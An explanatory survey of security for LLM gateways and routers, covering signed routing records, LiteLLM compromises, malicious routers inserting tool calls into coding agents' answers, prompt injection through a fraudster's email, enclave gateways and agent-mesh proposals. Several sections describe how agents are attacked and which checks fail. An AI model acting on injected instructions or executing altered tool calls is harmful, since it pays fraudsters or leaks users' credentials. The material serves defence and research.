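An investigator who has the full text can at least rerun the request without one of the five texts and see whether the model still proposes the change. Each version needs several runs because the model's output varies, and the provider may have retired the model by then. The investigation is easier if the calling service labelled each text's origin when it made the request, as in the systems described earlier.

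### Proving which model the gateway called

So far, the reader of a log has had to trust whoever runs the gateway. A dishonest operator could send a request to a cheaper model and record the name of the expensive one. An honest operator's log can also be wrong. OpenTelemetry notes that the provider's name is based on the information available to the recording software and may not be the actual provider.

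*Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance* presents a gateway whose clients can check this for themselves. The client states in advance which routes it will accept, in what the paper calls a request contract. One for the invoice service might be:

```
start:     small-1 at provider A, European address
fallback:  small-1 at provider B, European address,
           only after a timeout at A
attempts:  at most 2
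prices:    $3 new input, $0.30 cached input, $15 output
```

The part of the gateway that handles requests runs in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area whose memory the machine's operator cannot read. The process then works like this:

1. The hardware signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program in this area and the program's keys. The client checks it against its own list of acceptable programs.
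2. The client encrypts its request and contract so that only this program can read them. The rest of the gateway forwards them unread.
3. The program combines the contract with the operator's policy, keeps only what both allow, and calls a provider after checking the identity of the provider's server.
4. It passes the answer to the client piece by piece and updates a hash of everything it has sent.
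5. When the answer ends, it signs a record of every attempt, the tokens the provider reported, the charge and the hash.
6. The client checks the signature, compares the attempts with its contract, and recomputes the charge and the hash.

The order of the attempts matters as well as the destinations:

| What the signed record shows | The client's decision |
|---|---|
| A answered | Accept |
| A timed out, then B answered | Accept |
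| B answered, with no attempt at A | Reject |
| A failed with an error other than a timeout, then B answered | Reject |
| A timed out, then B's model answered from a different address | Reject |

The third row would catch an operator who skipped provider A because B was cheaper. A list of permitted providers would allow the switch, since B is on it.

The client recomputes the charge with the same arithmetic as PayPal's gateway, using the prices in its contract and the token counts the provider reported. For the morning summary, it would again get $0.0132.

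The researchers tried 41 scenarios. The client rejected records that someone had changed or swapped between requests, and answers with pieces missing, repeated or in the wrong order. It also rejected a record that left out a failed first attempt and kept only the successful fallback, even though the answer was complete. The researchers also put markers in a prompt, an answer and a provider credential. An ordinary gateway exposed all three to its operator, while the gateway they were testing exposed none.

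They also sent 30 live requests to GPT-5.5 through a prototype in Amazon's cloud, and the client confirmed all 30. The contracts for these requests each allowed only one route, so the fallback rules have been tested only on simulated failures.

The added delay was small. With one request at a time, the 95th-percentile delay was 0.442 milliseconds higher than with an ordinary gateway. The peak rate was 79% of the ordinary gateway's. These measurements come from a single Apple computer without the isolated environment, so they don't include any slowdown from the isolation. In the cloud prototype, checking the attestation and setting up encryption each took about 4 to 5 milliseconds, but each happened only once per session.

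The signed record is good evidence of what the gateway did. If the operator's part of the gateway changed an account number in a tool call on its way back, the answer would fail the client's checks. The invoice service should therefore wait for the signed record before it runs `change_payment_record`. The record would not protect against a malicious email that leads the model to propose a harmful call, because a call the model really proposed passes every check.

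The proof shows that the gateway reached the provider's authenticated server and asked for `small-1`, but the provider could still have run a different model. The token counts are also reported by the provider.

Signed records can't prove that none are missing. An operator can't forge a record but can delete one or never deliver it. The invoice service would notice that a request it had just sent had no valid record, but an auditor who saw only the operator's archive would not. The service therefore has to keep its own list of the requests it has sent, for the auditor to compare with the archive.

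## Attacks on gateways and dishonest gateways

An ordinary gateway doesn't produce signed records like these, so its users have to trust whoever controls it. That may be the company's own administrator, an outside operator or an intruder, and all of them have much the same access.

The gateway has this access because the invoice service's encrypted connection ends there. The gateway decrypts the request, reads it, and sends it to the provider over a second encrypted connection. Between the two connections, it holds every prompt and answer as readable text. It can also use every provider's key, because it attaches those keys to requests.

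Someone who controls the gateway can read suppliers' bank details in the prompts and run up bills with the API keys. They can also change the model's answers before they reach the service. If the model proposes a payment to a supplier's confirmed account, they can replace the account number, and the service receives a correctly formatted tool call that the model did not generate. This attack does not require prompt injection, and a better model would not prevent it.

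### The attacks on LiteLLM in 2026

LiteLLM has had the most publicly reported security problems, partly because so many companies use it. According to Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise*, the cloud security company Wiz found LiteLLM in about a third of the cloud environments in its data.

In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install Python packages. Both versions collected credentials and cryptocurrency wallets (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*). The attackers did not have to break into a gateway, because companies installed the malicious code themselves.

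Accounts differ on how attackers distributed malicious releases of LiteLLM. Some describe it as dependency confusion, in which an installer fetches an attacker's package in place of the intended one. The blog post *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026) instead cites reporting that they stole a PyPI publishing token through an earlier compromise of the security scanner Trivy. A stolen token seems the better explanation, because the releases appeared under LiteLLM's own name.

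The flaws that became public later in the year were in LiteLLM's own code. These four show the range:

| What was wrong | What an attacker needed | What the attacker could get |
|---|---|---|
| Three flaws that an attacker could combine | An ordinary, low-privilege account | Full control of the server |
| A settings page did not check that the user was an administrator | A read-only account | Secret files on the server |
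| A login check accepted any token at all | Network access | The tools connected to the gateway |
| Users could change where the gateway sent a request | Any valid virtual key | The provider keys |

Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes the three combined flaws, which the company reported to LiteLLM's developers in February. One flaw, in a feature that runs customers' own safety checks, let an attacker run any code on the server. The developers fixed all three by early May, and the details became public in June. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Obsidian rated the combination 9.9 out of 10 for severity.

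The last flaw in the table matters most for per-service authorisation. A stolen virtual key for the invoice service should let its holder spend at most $300, and only on `small-1`. With this flaw, the holder could make the gateway send a request to the holder's own server with the company's provider key attached. The gateway checked requests against a list of forbidden settings, but the list was incomplete and the check missed settings nested inside others. With a list of permitted settings, the gateway would have refused any setting not on the list, just as the invoice service's rule refuses by default.

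LiteLLM's developers began releasing fixes for this flaw on 9 August and made it public on 26 August. A database of known flaws in Python packages added it on 1 October, along with ten others, nine of which had been public since June. A company whose scanner relied only on that database would presumably have learned of those nine more than three months late. None of the eleven is listed as affecting version 1.97.0 or later.

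The March attack hurt companies that updated quickly, but the later flaws hurt those that updated slowly. A reasonable compromise might be for companies to wait a few days before installing routine releases, but to install security fixes as soon as they have checked that the fixes come from the developers.

### Open doors and actual break-ins

In February 2026, Wiz scanned 3,074 LiteLLM gateways that anyone on the internet could reach, and 294 of them (9.6%) accepted the example administrator key from LiteLLM's documentation. Of these, 191 required no authentication at all. The other 103 presumably did check keys, but their owners had never changed the example. Wiz published the results on 9 September and reported that two common ways of installing LiteLLM still used the example key by default.

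Wiz could not reach gateways inside company networks, so its scan doesn't show how common the mistake is there. The owners of those gateways may be more careful, or less careful because they think nobody outside can connect.

Attackers look for this mistake. Zenity Labs' *A Read-Only Account is All it Takes to Own a LiteLLM Server* reports about 3,900 requests from 73 addresses to LiteLLM's administrative functions. Some senders guessed example keys, and others tried the settings flaw in the table. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* reports that Wiz also ran decoy servers and saw attackers use the faulty login check, sometimes with a one-character token.

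In August, Microsoft (2026) described what intruders did once inside a real LiteLLM gateway. It concluded with high confidence that they had probably got in through the gateway's exposed interface. The evidence fitted two known flaws, one that let a logged-in user run commands and another that could let an attacker skip the login.

The intruders searched the gateway's environment variables (settings a program receives when it starts) for provider keys, the master key, and the address and password of the gateway's database. They then copied the list of models and the virtual keys from the database. They also installed software to mine cryptocurrency, removed rival miners' scheduled tasks, and added their own login key so they could return.

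Microsoft investigated another break-in at the same time, on RAGFlow, a document search system. The intruders changed the program so that it sent them each new provider key as a user entered it. A company that replaced its leaked keys before cleaning the server would have given the intruders the new ones too.

Microsoft advises companies to treat gateways as "Tier-0 secrets stores", the class of system that gets the strictest protection. It recommends keeping management pages off the public internet, storing provider keys in a managed secret store rather than in environment variables, and blocking outgoing connections except to the providers and other services that the gateway needs. PayPal already fetches its keys from a managed secret store. Doing so would have defeated the first step of the LiteLLM intrusion, but an intruder who can run code as the gateway can presumably request the keys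 from the store just as the gateway does. Blocking outgoing connections is therefore also worthwhile, because it makes stolen keys harder to send away.

### Testing 428 routers

Some operators are dishonest from the start. In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 428 gateways (which they call routers) run by strangers. They bought access to 28 on the marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from shops hosted by Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. People use such services because they are cheap, or because a provider doesn't serve their country.

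For each router, the researchers opened an account and ran a coding agent through it on ordinary programming tasks inside a sandbox. The sandbox ran every tool call that came back and recorded network connections, file changes and new processes. A separate agent reviewed anything suspicious. The researchers also let the routers see decoy AWS credentials and the key to a cryptocurrency wallet.

| What the router did | Paid (28) | Free (400) |
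|---|---|---|
| Put malicious code into a tool call | 1 | 8 |
| Did so only under certain conditions | 0 | 2 |
| Exposed AWS credentials that someone then used | 0 | 17 |
| Exposed a wallet that someone then emptied | 0 | 1 |

The wallet held less than $50. The middle rows overlap, because the two routers with conditions are among the eight free ones that inserted code.

One of those two attacked only after the first 50 requests. The other attacked only when the agent was working on a project in the programming languages Rust or Go and seemed to be running commands without asking its user. A company that tried either router for an afternoon could easily have found nothing wrong. The researchers may also have missed routers that attack only under conditions their tests didn't meet.

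*The Cost of Proxies* (2026) points out that the sample comes from the part of the market where trouble is most likely. Most of the free routers used one of two open-source templates, and the study did not test established services such as OpenRouter, which passes requests to many providers. One of the 28 paid routers was bad, so the true share among similar routers could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 18%. That range is too wide to show whether paid routers are safer than free ones.

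It's also hard to tell who stole the credentials. The customer chooses only the first seller, which may buy access from a larger reseller, which may in turn use another service, and each of them can read everything that passes through it. If someone uses a decoy credential, any of these intermediaries could have taken it.

### How honest routers become dangerous

In the first of two further experiments on these chains, Liu and colleagues leaked one of their own OpenAI keys in Chinese forums and chat groups where router operators gather. Strangers used the key to generate 100 million tokens, and traffic from more than seven sessions of OpenAI's coding agent Codex ran through it. The researchers could not tell whether these strangers were router operators.

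The researchers then set up badly protected routers as decoys, which received more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts from 147 addresses. Other people's routers sent about two billion tokens of traffic through the decoys. The researchers could read 99 different credentials in 440 Codex sessions, whose users had probably never heard of the decoys. In 401 of those sessions, the agent ran commands without asking for approval, so an attacker in the researchers' position could have inserted a command.

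These results seem more worrying than the nine malicious routers, because an operator who intends no harm can still send customers' traffic using a stolen key or through an unsafe server.

Pooling customers under one provider account can also cause leaks even when the gateway is honest. Providers keep each customer organisation's cached prompts separate, but OpenRouter by default sent many users' requests under its own shared credentials. *CacheProbe* (2026) found that this let one user test whether another had recently sent a particular text, and potentially reconstruct what the other had sent. The leak disappeared when users supplied their own provider keys. A company's own gateway could have a milder version of this problem. If the provider separates caches by organisation and all the company's services belong to the same organisation, one service could probe another's prompts.

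### What a client can check for itself

Liu and colleagues tested three defences that a client can run without help from the router or provider. They used artificial examples, including 1,000 harmless commands.

A policy check refused commands that downloaded from unlisted sites or installed unlisted packages. It blocked all 1,000 attacks and wrongly refused 1% of harmless commands. But when an attacker knew about the check and put malicious code on a permitted site, every attack got through.

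Another defence scored each tool call for suspicious features. It flagged 89% of simple attacks, but only about half of those that misspelled a package name or waited for a trigger. It wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless calls. The researchers also tested a log of requests and answers, which took about 1.26 kilobytes per entry. The log did not prevent attacks, but it could help someone work out later which sessions a dishonest router had affected.

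Some policy checks are stronger than the one that failed. That check permitted a website, which can hold millions of files, some of them uploaded by attackers. The invoice company's list contains only confirmed accounts, so a thief's account is not on it. If the company checks `change_payment_record` against this list at the tool, as recommended earlier, the check rejects the thief's account whether it came from a fraudulent email or a dishonest gateway.

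Liu and colleagues think the real remedy is for providers to sign their answers, including the arguments of tool calls, so that a client can detect any change. They found no major provider that did this. Signing wouldn't stop a router from copying secrets, because the router reads the request before the provider has anything to sign.

### Later tests of routers and relays

The April study counted malicious routers but did not measure what coding agents do with altered answers. In July, Fu and colleagues tested this with Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode. They wrote 400 malicious insertions at four levels of subtlety. At the crudest level, the router replaced the whole answer with a malicious tool call. At the two middle levels, it added the call to an otherwise genuine answer or rewrote the explanation to match the call. At the subtlest level, it had a model regenerate the whole answer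 so that the malicious call read like part of it.

Without added protection, none of the four agents stopped any of the attacks at any level. This is expected because an agent that receives only the altered answer has nothing to compare it with. Lists of permitted commands and review by another model each helped in some settings, but neither prevented the attacks completely.

In November, Wu, Zhao and colleagues tested 20 "relays", their term for services that resell GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both (*What the Middleman Delivers*, 2026). They chose relays that have English websites and accept cards or PayPal, so this sample is probably closer to what a small Western company would buy.

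They found no malicious insertions in 3,332 answers about code and software setup. This is compatible with the April study, because if 2% of these relays inserted code, a sample of 20 would include no such relay about two times in three. The requests were also simple and harmless, and might not have met trigger conditions like those in the April study.

Four relays also returned tool calls after the researchers had explicitly switched tools off, though none did in a repeat test 11 to 18 days later. A service that runs every tool call it receives would have run those calls.

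Wu and colleagues also compared the relays' answers to factual questions with answers from the official services. They found differences at seven of the ten cheaper relays and two of the ten that charged the official price or more. The answers might differ because a relay is using a cheaper model, but changed instructions or stored answers could also explain it. With so few relays, the gap between the price groups could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

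Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for the same request. At least one charged for the extra tokens. At the price of `small-1`, 4,200 extra tokens of new input would cost:

```
4,200 × $3 / 1,000,000 = $0.0126
```

This would almost double the $0.0132 cost of the invoice service's morning summary, and 60,000 extra tokens would add 18 cents. The customer's bill would still match the relay's listed prices, because the relay also reports the number of tokens. A company can check the reported number by occasionally sending the same request directly to the provider.

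### Sealing the gateway

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a gateway called AEGIS that hides traffic from its own operator. It handles prompts and answers inside an enclave, another name for the trusted execution environment described earlier. The operator's ordinary software, which the paper calls the host, still manages accounts, billing and the choice of provider.

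A request from the invoice service would go through AEGIS like this:

1. A small program beside the service connects to the enclave. The hardware supplies a signed statement that contains a hash of the enclave's code and the key for this connection.
2. The program compares the hash with the one it expects. If they differ, it sends nothing.
3. If they match, it sends the request, encrypted so that only the enclave can read it.
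4. The enclave tells the host which model the service wants and passes on the service's inbound credential. It doesn't send any of the prompt.
5. The host checks the credential, chooses an account with a provider, and gives the enclave that account's provider credential.
6. The enclave sends the request to the provider unchanged. The provider's address is part of the enclave's code, so the host cannot redirect the request to a server of its own.
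7. The enclave returns the answer unchanged and tells the host how many tokens to bill.

The order of the first three steps matters. Xie and colleagues say that earlier gateways with enclaves let the client check the code only after sending its prompt, when a dishonest operator may already have read the prompt.

A matching hash proves which code is running, but someone still has to read that code to check that it is honest. To make this easier, the researchers kept the trusted part to 851 lines, compared with about 52,000 in PayPal's whole gateway. Anyone can also rebuild the program from its source and get the same hash. When the researchers planted ten faults and asked two coding agents to find them, one found eight and the other found all ten. That is encouraging for a customer who wants an agent to review the code, though a clever operator might hide a fault better than the researchers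 did.

In the researchers' tests, AEGIS blocked four kinds of attack that succeeded against an ordinary router: inserted commands, misspelled packages, attacks that waited for a trigger, and theft of secrets from prompts. AEGIS added about 6 milliseconds to each request, roughly what PayPal's gateway adds for its other work.

The host can still see the length and timing of each request and answer, the provider, the number of tokens and the service's inbound credential. It can also make any request fail, and it chooses the account. The signed routing records described earlier let the client check that choice against a contract, but AEGIS doesn't. AEGIS also isn't designed to protect against attacks on the enclave's hardware, dishonest providers, or models that propose harmful calls on their own.

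Because the host also supplies the provider credentials, an intruder like the one Microsoft described would presumably still get the company's keys, but not its prompts. AEGIS protects better against a dishonest operator than against key theft.

AEGIS also gives up some useful features of a gateway. The enclave forwards requests without converting their format, so a service can't switch providers without changing its code. The host can enforce a list of models and a budget, but because it can't read the request, it can't remove personal data or check which tools the request defines. A company could move those checks into the enclave, but its users would then have to trust more code. AEGIS therefore seems best suited to a gateway run by an outsider, since a company that runs its own will often want it to read the traffic.

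### Theft beyond the gateway

Even an honest, well-protected gateway has to send the prompt to whoever runs the model. In November 2026, the security company Dragos reported that intruders had been stealing prompts from companies that run models for others.

Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services (*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter*, 2026). Each contained a unique web address and a set of fake AWS credentials. If anyone tried to log in with the credentials, Dragos could tell which prompt they came from, and therefore which service it had sent them to. The test ran from July to November, and the earliest breach it found began in mid-July (Faisal, *OpenRouter Boots Three AI Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft*, 2026).

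At least three providers showed signs of stolen data, and all three learned of it from Dragos. The Chinese account *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026) reports that in one breach, the thieves took everything Dragos sent to the provider during several short periods, and somebody tried some of the credentials within hours. It also reports that in the other two, some of the stolen prompts carried a request for zero data retention, under which a provider does not routinely store prompts after answering. This setting can't stop an intruder from copying prompts as they arrive.

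On 22 November, OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had dropped three providers and withdrawn the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, some of them only as a precaution. It had also told customers who might be affected. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. By 1 December, OpenRouter had not named the three providers and Dragos had not named the ones it found breached, so the two groups may not be the same.

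Not all of the incidents involved theft. The Chinese AI company MiniMax said that its security monitoring had copied web addresses from some forwarded requests, including ones labelled for zero retention, and had automatically visited some of them. It switched this off for the affected routes and deleted the stored addresses. Apart from those visits, MiniMax found no sign that prompts or answers had reached outsiders. But if a prompt contains a private link that works for anyone who has it, the provider leaks data just by visiting the link.

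A company's gateway can reduce this risk by sending confidential work only to providers the company has chosen, and by removing secrets from prompts before sending them. It can also plant decoy credentials in its own prompts, as Dragos did. These measures don't protect text the model needs to read. For example, if the invoice service asks for a summary of a supplier's prices, the gateway has to send those prices to the provider.

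### One gateway or forty keys

All these incidents raise the question of whether a company is safer without a gateway. The alternative is to leave keys in every service, which has its own risks. A rough calculation helps to compare them. Suppose a company has forty services, and each has a 2% chance of losing its key in a given year. Let `q` be the chance that someone breaks into the gateway and takes forty separate keys from it:

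```
One shared key in forty services:  1 − 0.98^40 ≈ 55% chance of losing it
A separate key in each service:    40 × 0.02 = 0.8 keys lost a year
Forty separate keys in a gateway:  40 × q keys lost a year
```

The 2% figure is invented, and the first line assumes that the services fail independently, but the comparison holds for other small numbers. Sharing one key across forty services is the worst arrangement, because a thief only has to break into the weakest of them to get the key. A gateway would have to be very badly run to be riskier than that.

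The choice is closer if each service has its own key. The gateway then loses fewer keys on average only if it is harder to break into than a typical service, which here means `q` is below 2%. A careful company can probably manage this, since one system is easier to protect well than forty. The 103 gateways with an unchanged example key suggest that many companies don't.

Average losses also don't show how bad the worst case is. Forty separate thefts would expose about as many keys as one break-in at the gateway, but they would rarely happen in the same week. An intruder in the gateway gets all the keys at once, and can also read every service's prompts and change its tool calls, which a thief who copies one service's key from a file cannot do.

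However, one attack can sometimes steal keys that are spread across many services. LiteLLM can also be used as a library inside a service. If all forty services had used it that way and installed one of the malicious versions in March, the attackers could have collected forty sets of keys even if the company had no gateway. The company would then have had to clean up forty programs, and might not have known which ones were affected.

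A company can also make its gateway less valuable to a thief. Narrow, short-lived provider credentials limit what an intruder can take away, though not what the intruder can do while inside. The company can run separate gateways for its most sensitive work, so that a flaw in the gateway developers use for experiments doesn't expose payment data. It can also keep the check on payments outside the gateway.

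A gateway seems the better choice for a company with forty services and staff to maintain it. A company with three services and nobody to install security fixes is probably safer giving each service its own provider key with a low spending limit.

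## How far the comparison with service meshes holds

A service mesh is software that manages the connections between a company's own programs. Model gateways share much of their design and some of their code with service meshes, and writers often describe them as service meshes for AI. But a mesh mainly controls which programs may call each other, while many decisions about language models depend on what a message contains.

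### How a service mesh works

Suppose the invoice company keeps its supplier accounts in a separate program, the payment records service, which the invoice service calls to change a record. In a mesh, proxies encrypt the connection, identify the caller, retry failed requests and record what happened, so the developers of the two services don't have to write code for these tasks.

In the best-known design, each service's traffic passes through its own sidecar proxy. Istio's *Security* describes a version that uses Envoy as the proxy. A control plane called istiod configures the proxies and issues identities. An agent beside each proxy creates a private key and requests a certificate from istiod, which checks the agent's credentials and signs a certificate that names the service. The agent repeats the process before the certificate expires.

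A call from the invoice service then works like this:

1. Istio reroutes the request to the invoice service's own proxy.
2. That proxy opens a mutual TLS connection to the proxy beside the payment records service.
3. It also checks that the identity in the other certificate is allowed to run the payment records service.
4. The receiving proxy checks whether its rules permit the request, and if so passes it on.

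The third step matters if an attacker has a valid certificate for another service, such as a test server, and diverts traffic to their own machine. The connection fails because the certificate's owner isn't authorised to run the payment records service.

A service mesh can give each service its own proxy, called a sidecar. *Meshlib* (2026) also describes meshes in which the services on one machine share a proxy, and others with a central group of proxies. Sidecars keep services well isolated, but each request passes through extra programs that copy and parse it again.

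### A mesh rule beside a gateway rule

An Istio rule that lets only the invoice service change supplier records might read:

```
apiVersion: security.istio.io/v1
kind: AuthorizationPolicy
metadata:
  name: payment-records
  namespace: accounts
spec:
  selector:
    matchLabels:
      app: payment-records
  action: ALLOW
  rules:
  - from:
    - source:
        principals: ["cluster.local/ns/accounts/sa/invoice-service"]
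    to:
    - operation:
        methods: ["POST"]
        paths: ["/suppliers/*"]
```

For a model gateway, agentgateway's *HTTP authorization* describes rules that apply to a single model, and agentgateway's *CEL reference* lists the facts they can use. A rule for `small-1` might read:

```
llm:
  models:
  - name: small-1
    provider: openAI
    params:
      apiKey: "$OPENAI_API_KEY"
    authorization:
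      rules:
      - require: 'llmRequest.max_tokens <= 1000'
      - allow: 'source.spiffeId ==
          "spiffe://cluster.local/ns/accounts/sa/invoice-service"'
```

Both rules give one named service a narrow permission, and the name comes from the same certificate. The Istio rule depends on the caller, the method and the path. The agentgateway rule also depends on the model and the maximum length of the answer, both of which are in the request body.

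### What carries over

| Feature | In a service mesh | In a model gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Workload identity | A certificate names each service | The gateway can read the name from the same certificate |
| Refusal by default | Applies once a service has an allow rule | Applies once a model has an allow rule |
| Central policy, local checks | The control plane sends rules to every proxy | Each copy of PayPal's gateway loads the same rules |
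| Uniform records | Every proxy records calls in the same form | The gateway does the same, and adds tokens and cost |
| Software | Often Envoy | Sometimes Envoy too |

Refusal by default is easy to misconfigure in both systems. Istio permits every request to a service that has no rules, and agentgateway does the same for a model that has none. If a model has only `deny` and `require` rules, agentgateway permits any request they don't block. An administrator who adds a model and forgets its `allow` rule may therefore open it to every service that can reach the gateway.

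A rule written as a refusal can also fail when information is missing, as with the spending limit earlier. The agentgateway rule `deny: 'jwt.aud != "my-service"'` is meant to exclude callers whose token is for a different recipient, but it doesn't stop a caller who sends no token. The equivalent `require` rule does. Istio has a similar weakness, because by default its proxies also accept unencrypted connections, which carry no verified identity. The Istio project strongly recommends requiring mutual TLS wherever a rule depends on the caller's name.

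A proxy can apply some rules by itself, such as one that lets the invoice service call the payment records service, but it needs usage counts shared with the other proxies to enforce a budget. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a sensible compromise, in which a sidecar beside each agent removes personal data and a central gateway enforces budgets.

The software is also converging. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation's *Istio brings future ready service mesh to the AI era* (2026) reports that 66% of organisations in the foundation's survey run generative AI workloads on Kubernetes, where service meshes are common. Istio 1.30 added experimental support for agentgateway, at first only for gateways, not for proxies inside the mesh. Istio's *Use agentgateway* now explains how to run it as a waypoint, a proxy that handles traffic for a group of services inside the mesh. Agentgateway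 support remains off by default.

### The facts that matter are in the body

*Towards an Agent Operating System* (Steinder and Franke, 2026) calls Envoy "blind to prompt content" and says it bases decisions on fixed fields in the headers. That fairly describes ordinary mesh rules. If `small-1` and `large-1` share an address, the Istio rule above can't permit one and refuse the other.

It is less fair to Envoy itself, which can pass a request's body to an outside program, as PayPal's gateway does. *vLLM Semantic Router* (2026) describes a system that uses the same feature to look for personal data and jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model ignore its safety rules. The system then chooses a model and can answer some requests from a cache. Clients send ordinary requests and don't need to know the router exists.

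Reading the body creates new ways for a rule to fail. agentgateway holds the body in memory up to a size limit, and if a request is larger, it can't evaluate a rule that refers to the whole body. If a company writes a `deny` rule for a phrase that appears in known attacks, an attacker could send an email long enough to push the request over the limit. The rule would not match, and the request would go through unless something else refused it.

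Checking identity first is better, since that check takes little compute and doesn't involve the attacker's text. Google Cloud's *Delegate authorization with Service Extensions* describes a gateway that checks the agent's certificate and permissions before it processes any content, and immediately rejects any request that fails.

### Where the mesh's identities end

When the invoice service calls the payment records service, both have certificates that the same mesh recognises, and the proxy on the receiving side enforces the rule. An outside model provider has no proxy in the company's mesh, so the gateway has to enforce the rule before the request leaves and then replace the service's identity with a credential the provider accepts.

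Workload identity federation narrows this gap, but the provider still decides which identities to accept and what they may do. The company can't install an Istio rule on the provider's servers.

The service also loses some assurance about where an answer came from. Inside the mesh, its proxy checks that it has reached the real payment records service. With a gateway in between, the service can check only that it has reached the gateway, which could have changed the provider's answer.

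The comparison holds better for models that the company runs itself. The company can put a proxy beside each model server that admits only requests from the gateway, which would stop services from calling the models directly.

### Unequal requests and risky retries

Calls to the payment records service probably all cost about the same, so a limit on their number is a reasonable limit on their cost. Requests to a model can differ enormously. At the earlier prices for `small-1`, without any caching:

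| Request | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort one short message | 200 | 20 | $0.0009 |
| Review a large set of contracts | 500,000 | 20,000 | $1.80 |

The second request costs 2,000 times as much as the first. A limit of 60 requests a minute would allow about five cents of spending per minute on the short messages, or $108 on the contracts. The invoice service's grant therefore limits request length and monthly spending as well as the number of requests.

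The difference also matters for a company that runs its own models. If a load balancer gives two servers the same number of requests, one of them may get all the long ones. Istio can instead have a separate program choose the server based on how important the request is and how much of each server's graphics memory is in use. When the servers are busy, the program may drop less important requests.

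Retries are also riskier for model calls. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) describes a mesh as routing requests between interchangeable copies of a service. If one copy of the payment records service can't return a supplier's address, another should return the same address. Two model answers are not interchangeable in this way, even if they come from the same model.

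If the connection breaks when the model has written most of a summary and a proxy resends the request, the provider may charge for both answers. The model might also ignore a hidden instruction in the email the first time, but follow it the second time and propose a payment change. If the service runs tool calls as they arrive, it could run one from each answer. PayPal's strict limits on retries avoid most of these problems.

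A mesh can also count a bad answer as a success. Steinder and Franke note that monitoring usually treats a service as healthy if it returns HTTP status 200, the code for success. A model that invents an invoice total returns the same code as one that reads the total correctly, so a mesh that checks only the status code will keep sending it requests.

### An allowed call with a hostile instruction

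Every call that results from the fraudster's email satisfies the mesh's rules, with genuine certificates and encrypted connections. The mesh allows the invoice service to call the gateway, and the gateway to call the provider. If the model proposes the payment change and the service runs it, the mesh also allows the invoice service to call the payment records service.

Steinder and Franke say that messages which reprogram the receiving agent have no byte-level equivalent. This seems a little too strong, since an ordinary mesh would also deliver a request containing an SQL injection. The more important difference is that developers can fully prevent SQL injection but not prompt injection.

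Separating the control plane from the data plane, as a mesh does, doesn't help either. It stops the email from changing istiod's rules, but the company's system prompt and the email travel in the same request body, and the model receives both as input. To separate them, the company needs something like CaMeL inside the calling service.

### Proposals to build meshes for agents

In *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026) propose extending the mesh to also check what agents send and do. Their design puts a sidecar beside each agent and a control plane where the agents can't reach it. They argue that the checks have to run outside the agent because one that attackers can manipulate can't be relied on to stop its own leaks.

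The sidecar sorts actions by risk. Fixed rules decide the clear cases, such as whether an agent may use a tool. A second component evaluates the context, including the user's request, the current task and how sensitive the data is. It can allow an action, refuse it, change it or refer it to a person.

The second component is needed because fixed rules can't stop an agent from telling an approved recipient too much. For example, a restaurant booking service may be an approved recipient, but it shouldn't receive a user's medical history. Tran and colleagues suggest checking each message against the sender, the recipient, the task and the kind of information it contains.

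For the invoice service, this could catch a payment change when the clerk asked only for a summary. It would help less if the clerk had asked for a change of bank details, because the fraudster's change would fit the task. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker may manipulate the context the agent supplies, and that the company loses control of data once it leaves. They also expect incoming messages to be harder to check than outgoing ones, because the sender can leave out or fake the information the check needs, which is a serious limitation for a service that reads strangers' emails. Their proposal is a reference design, and they report no measurements.

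*Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes an "agent mesh" and compares it directly with a service mesh. The agent mesh's data plane checks tool calls, messages between agents and access to data. It can allow an action, block it, remove or change part of it, or pause it until a person decides. A written specification sets out each agent's tools and budget, and which actions need approval.

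They built a prototype and ran it 50 times on each of three scenarios, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the agents' model. In half the runs they introduced a fault that showed every agent the definitions of all the tools, although each agent still had permission to use only its own.

| Scenario | Forbidden actions proposed, normal runs | Forbidden actions proposed, runs with the fault | Forbidden actions carried out | Average human reviews per run |
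|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research assistant | 2 | 56 | 0 | 1.3 |
| Emergency response | 7 | 45 | 0 | 4.3 |
| Supply chain | 7 | 86 | 0 | 9.3 |

The middle columns show how often agents try tools that they can see but may not use. The zeros are less informative, because the mesh checks each call against a list of permissions before it runs. Luo and Leon-Garcia say that these figures are not a security or performance evaluation. A script approved every request for human review. Real staff who received nine such requests in each run might soon approve them almost automatically. The prototype runs as a single program, so it doesn't test whether an agent could bypass a network of separate proxies.

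Unlike Istio's control plane, Luo and Leon-Garcia's can be a language model that reads reports from the agents and decides whether to add agents, reroute work or change permissions. An injected instruction could reach the control plane through those reports. To limit the damage, a fixed program checks each proposed change against the specification, which the control plane can't alter. The model could still make a harmful choice that the specification allows.

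Steinder and Franke, of IBM, stress the mesh's limits but would still build on it, keeping sidecars and SPIFFE identities and adding information about an agent's goal, model and tools to its identity. At present, the invoice service has the same certificate whether it is summarising a genuine invoice or following a fraudster's instructions. They also point out that mesh rules depend on developers knowing in advance which services will communicate, while an agent may create helpers and choose new tools as it works. Their open-source prototype, rossoctl, runs on Kubernetes and uses sidecars for identity and authorisation, but they report no measurements of how well it works.

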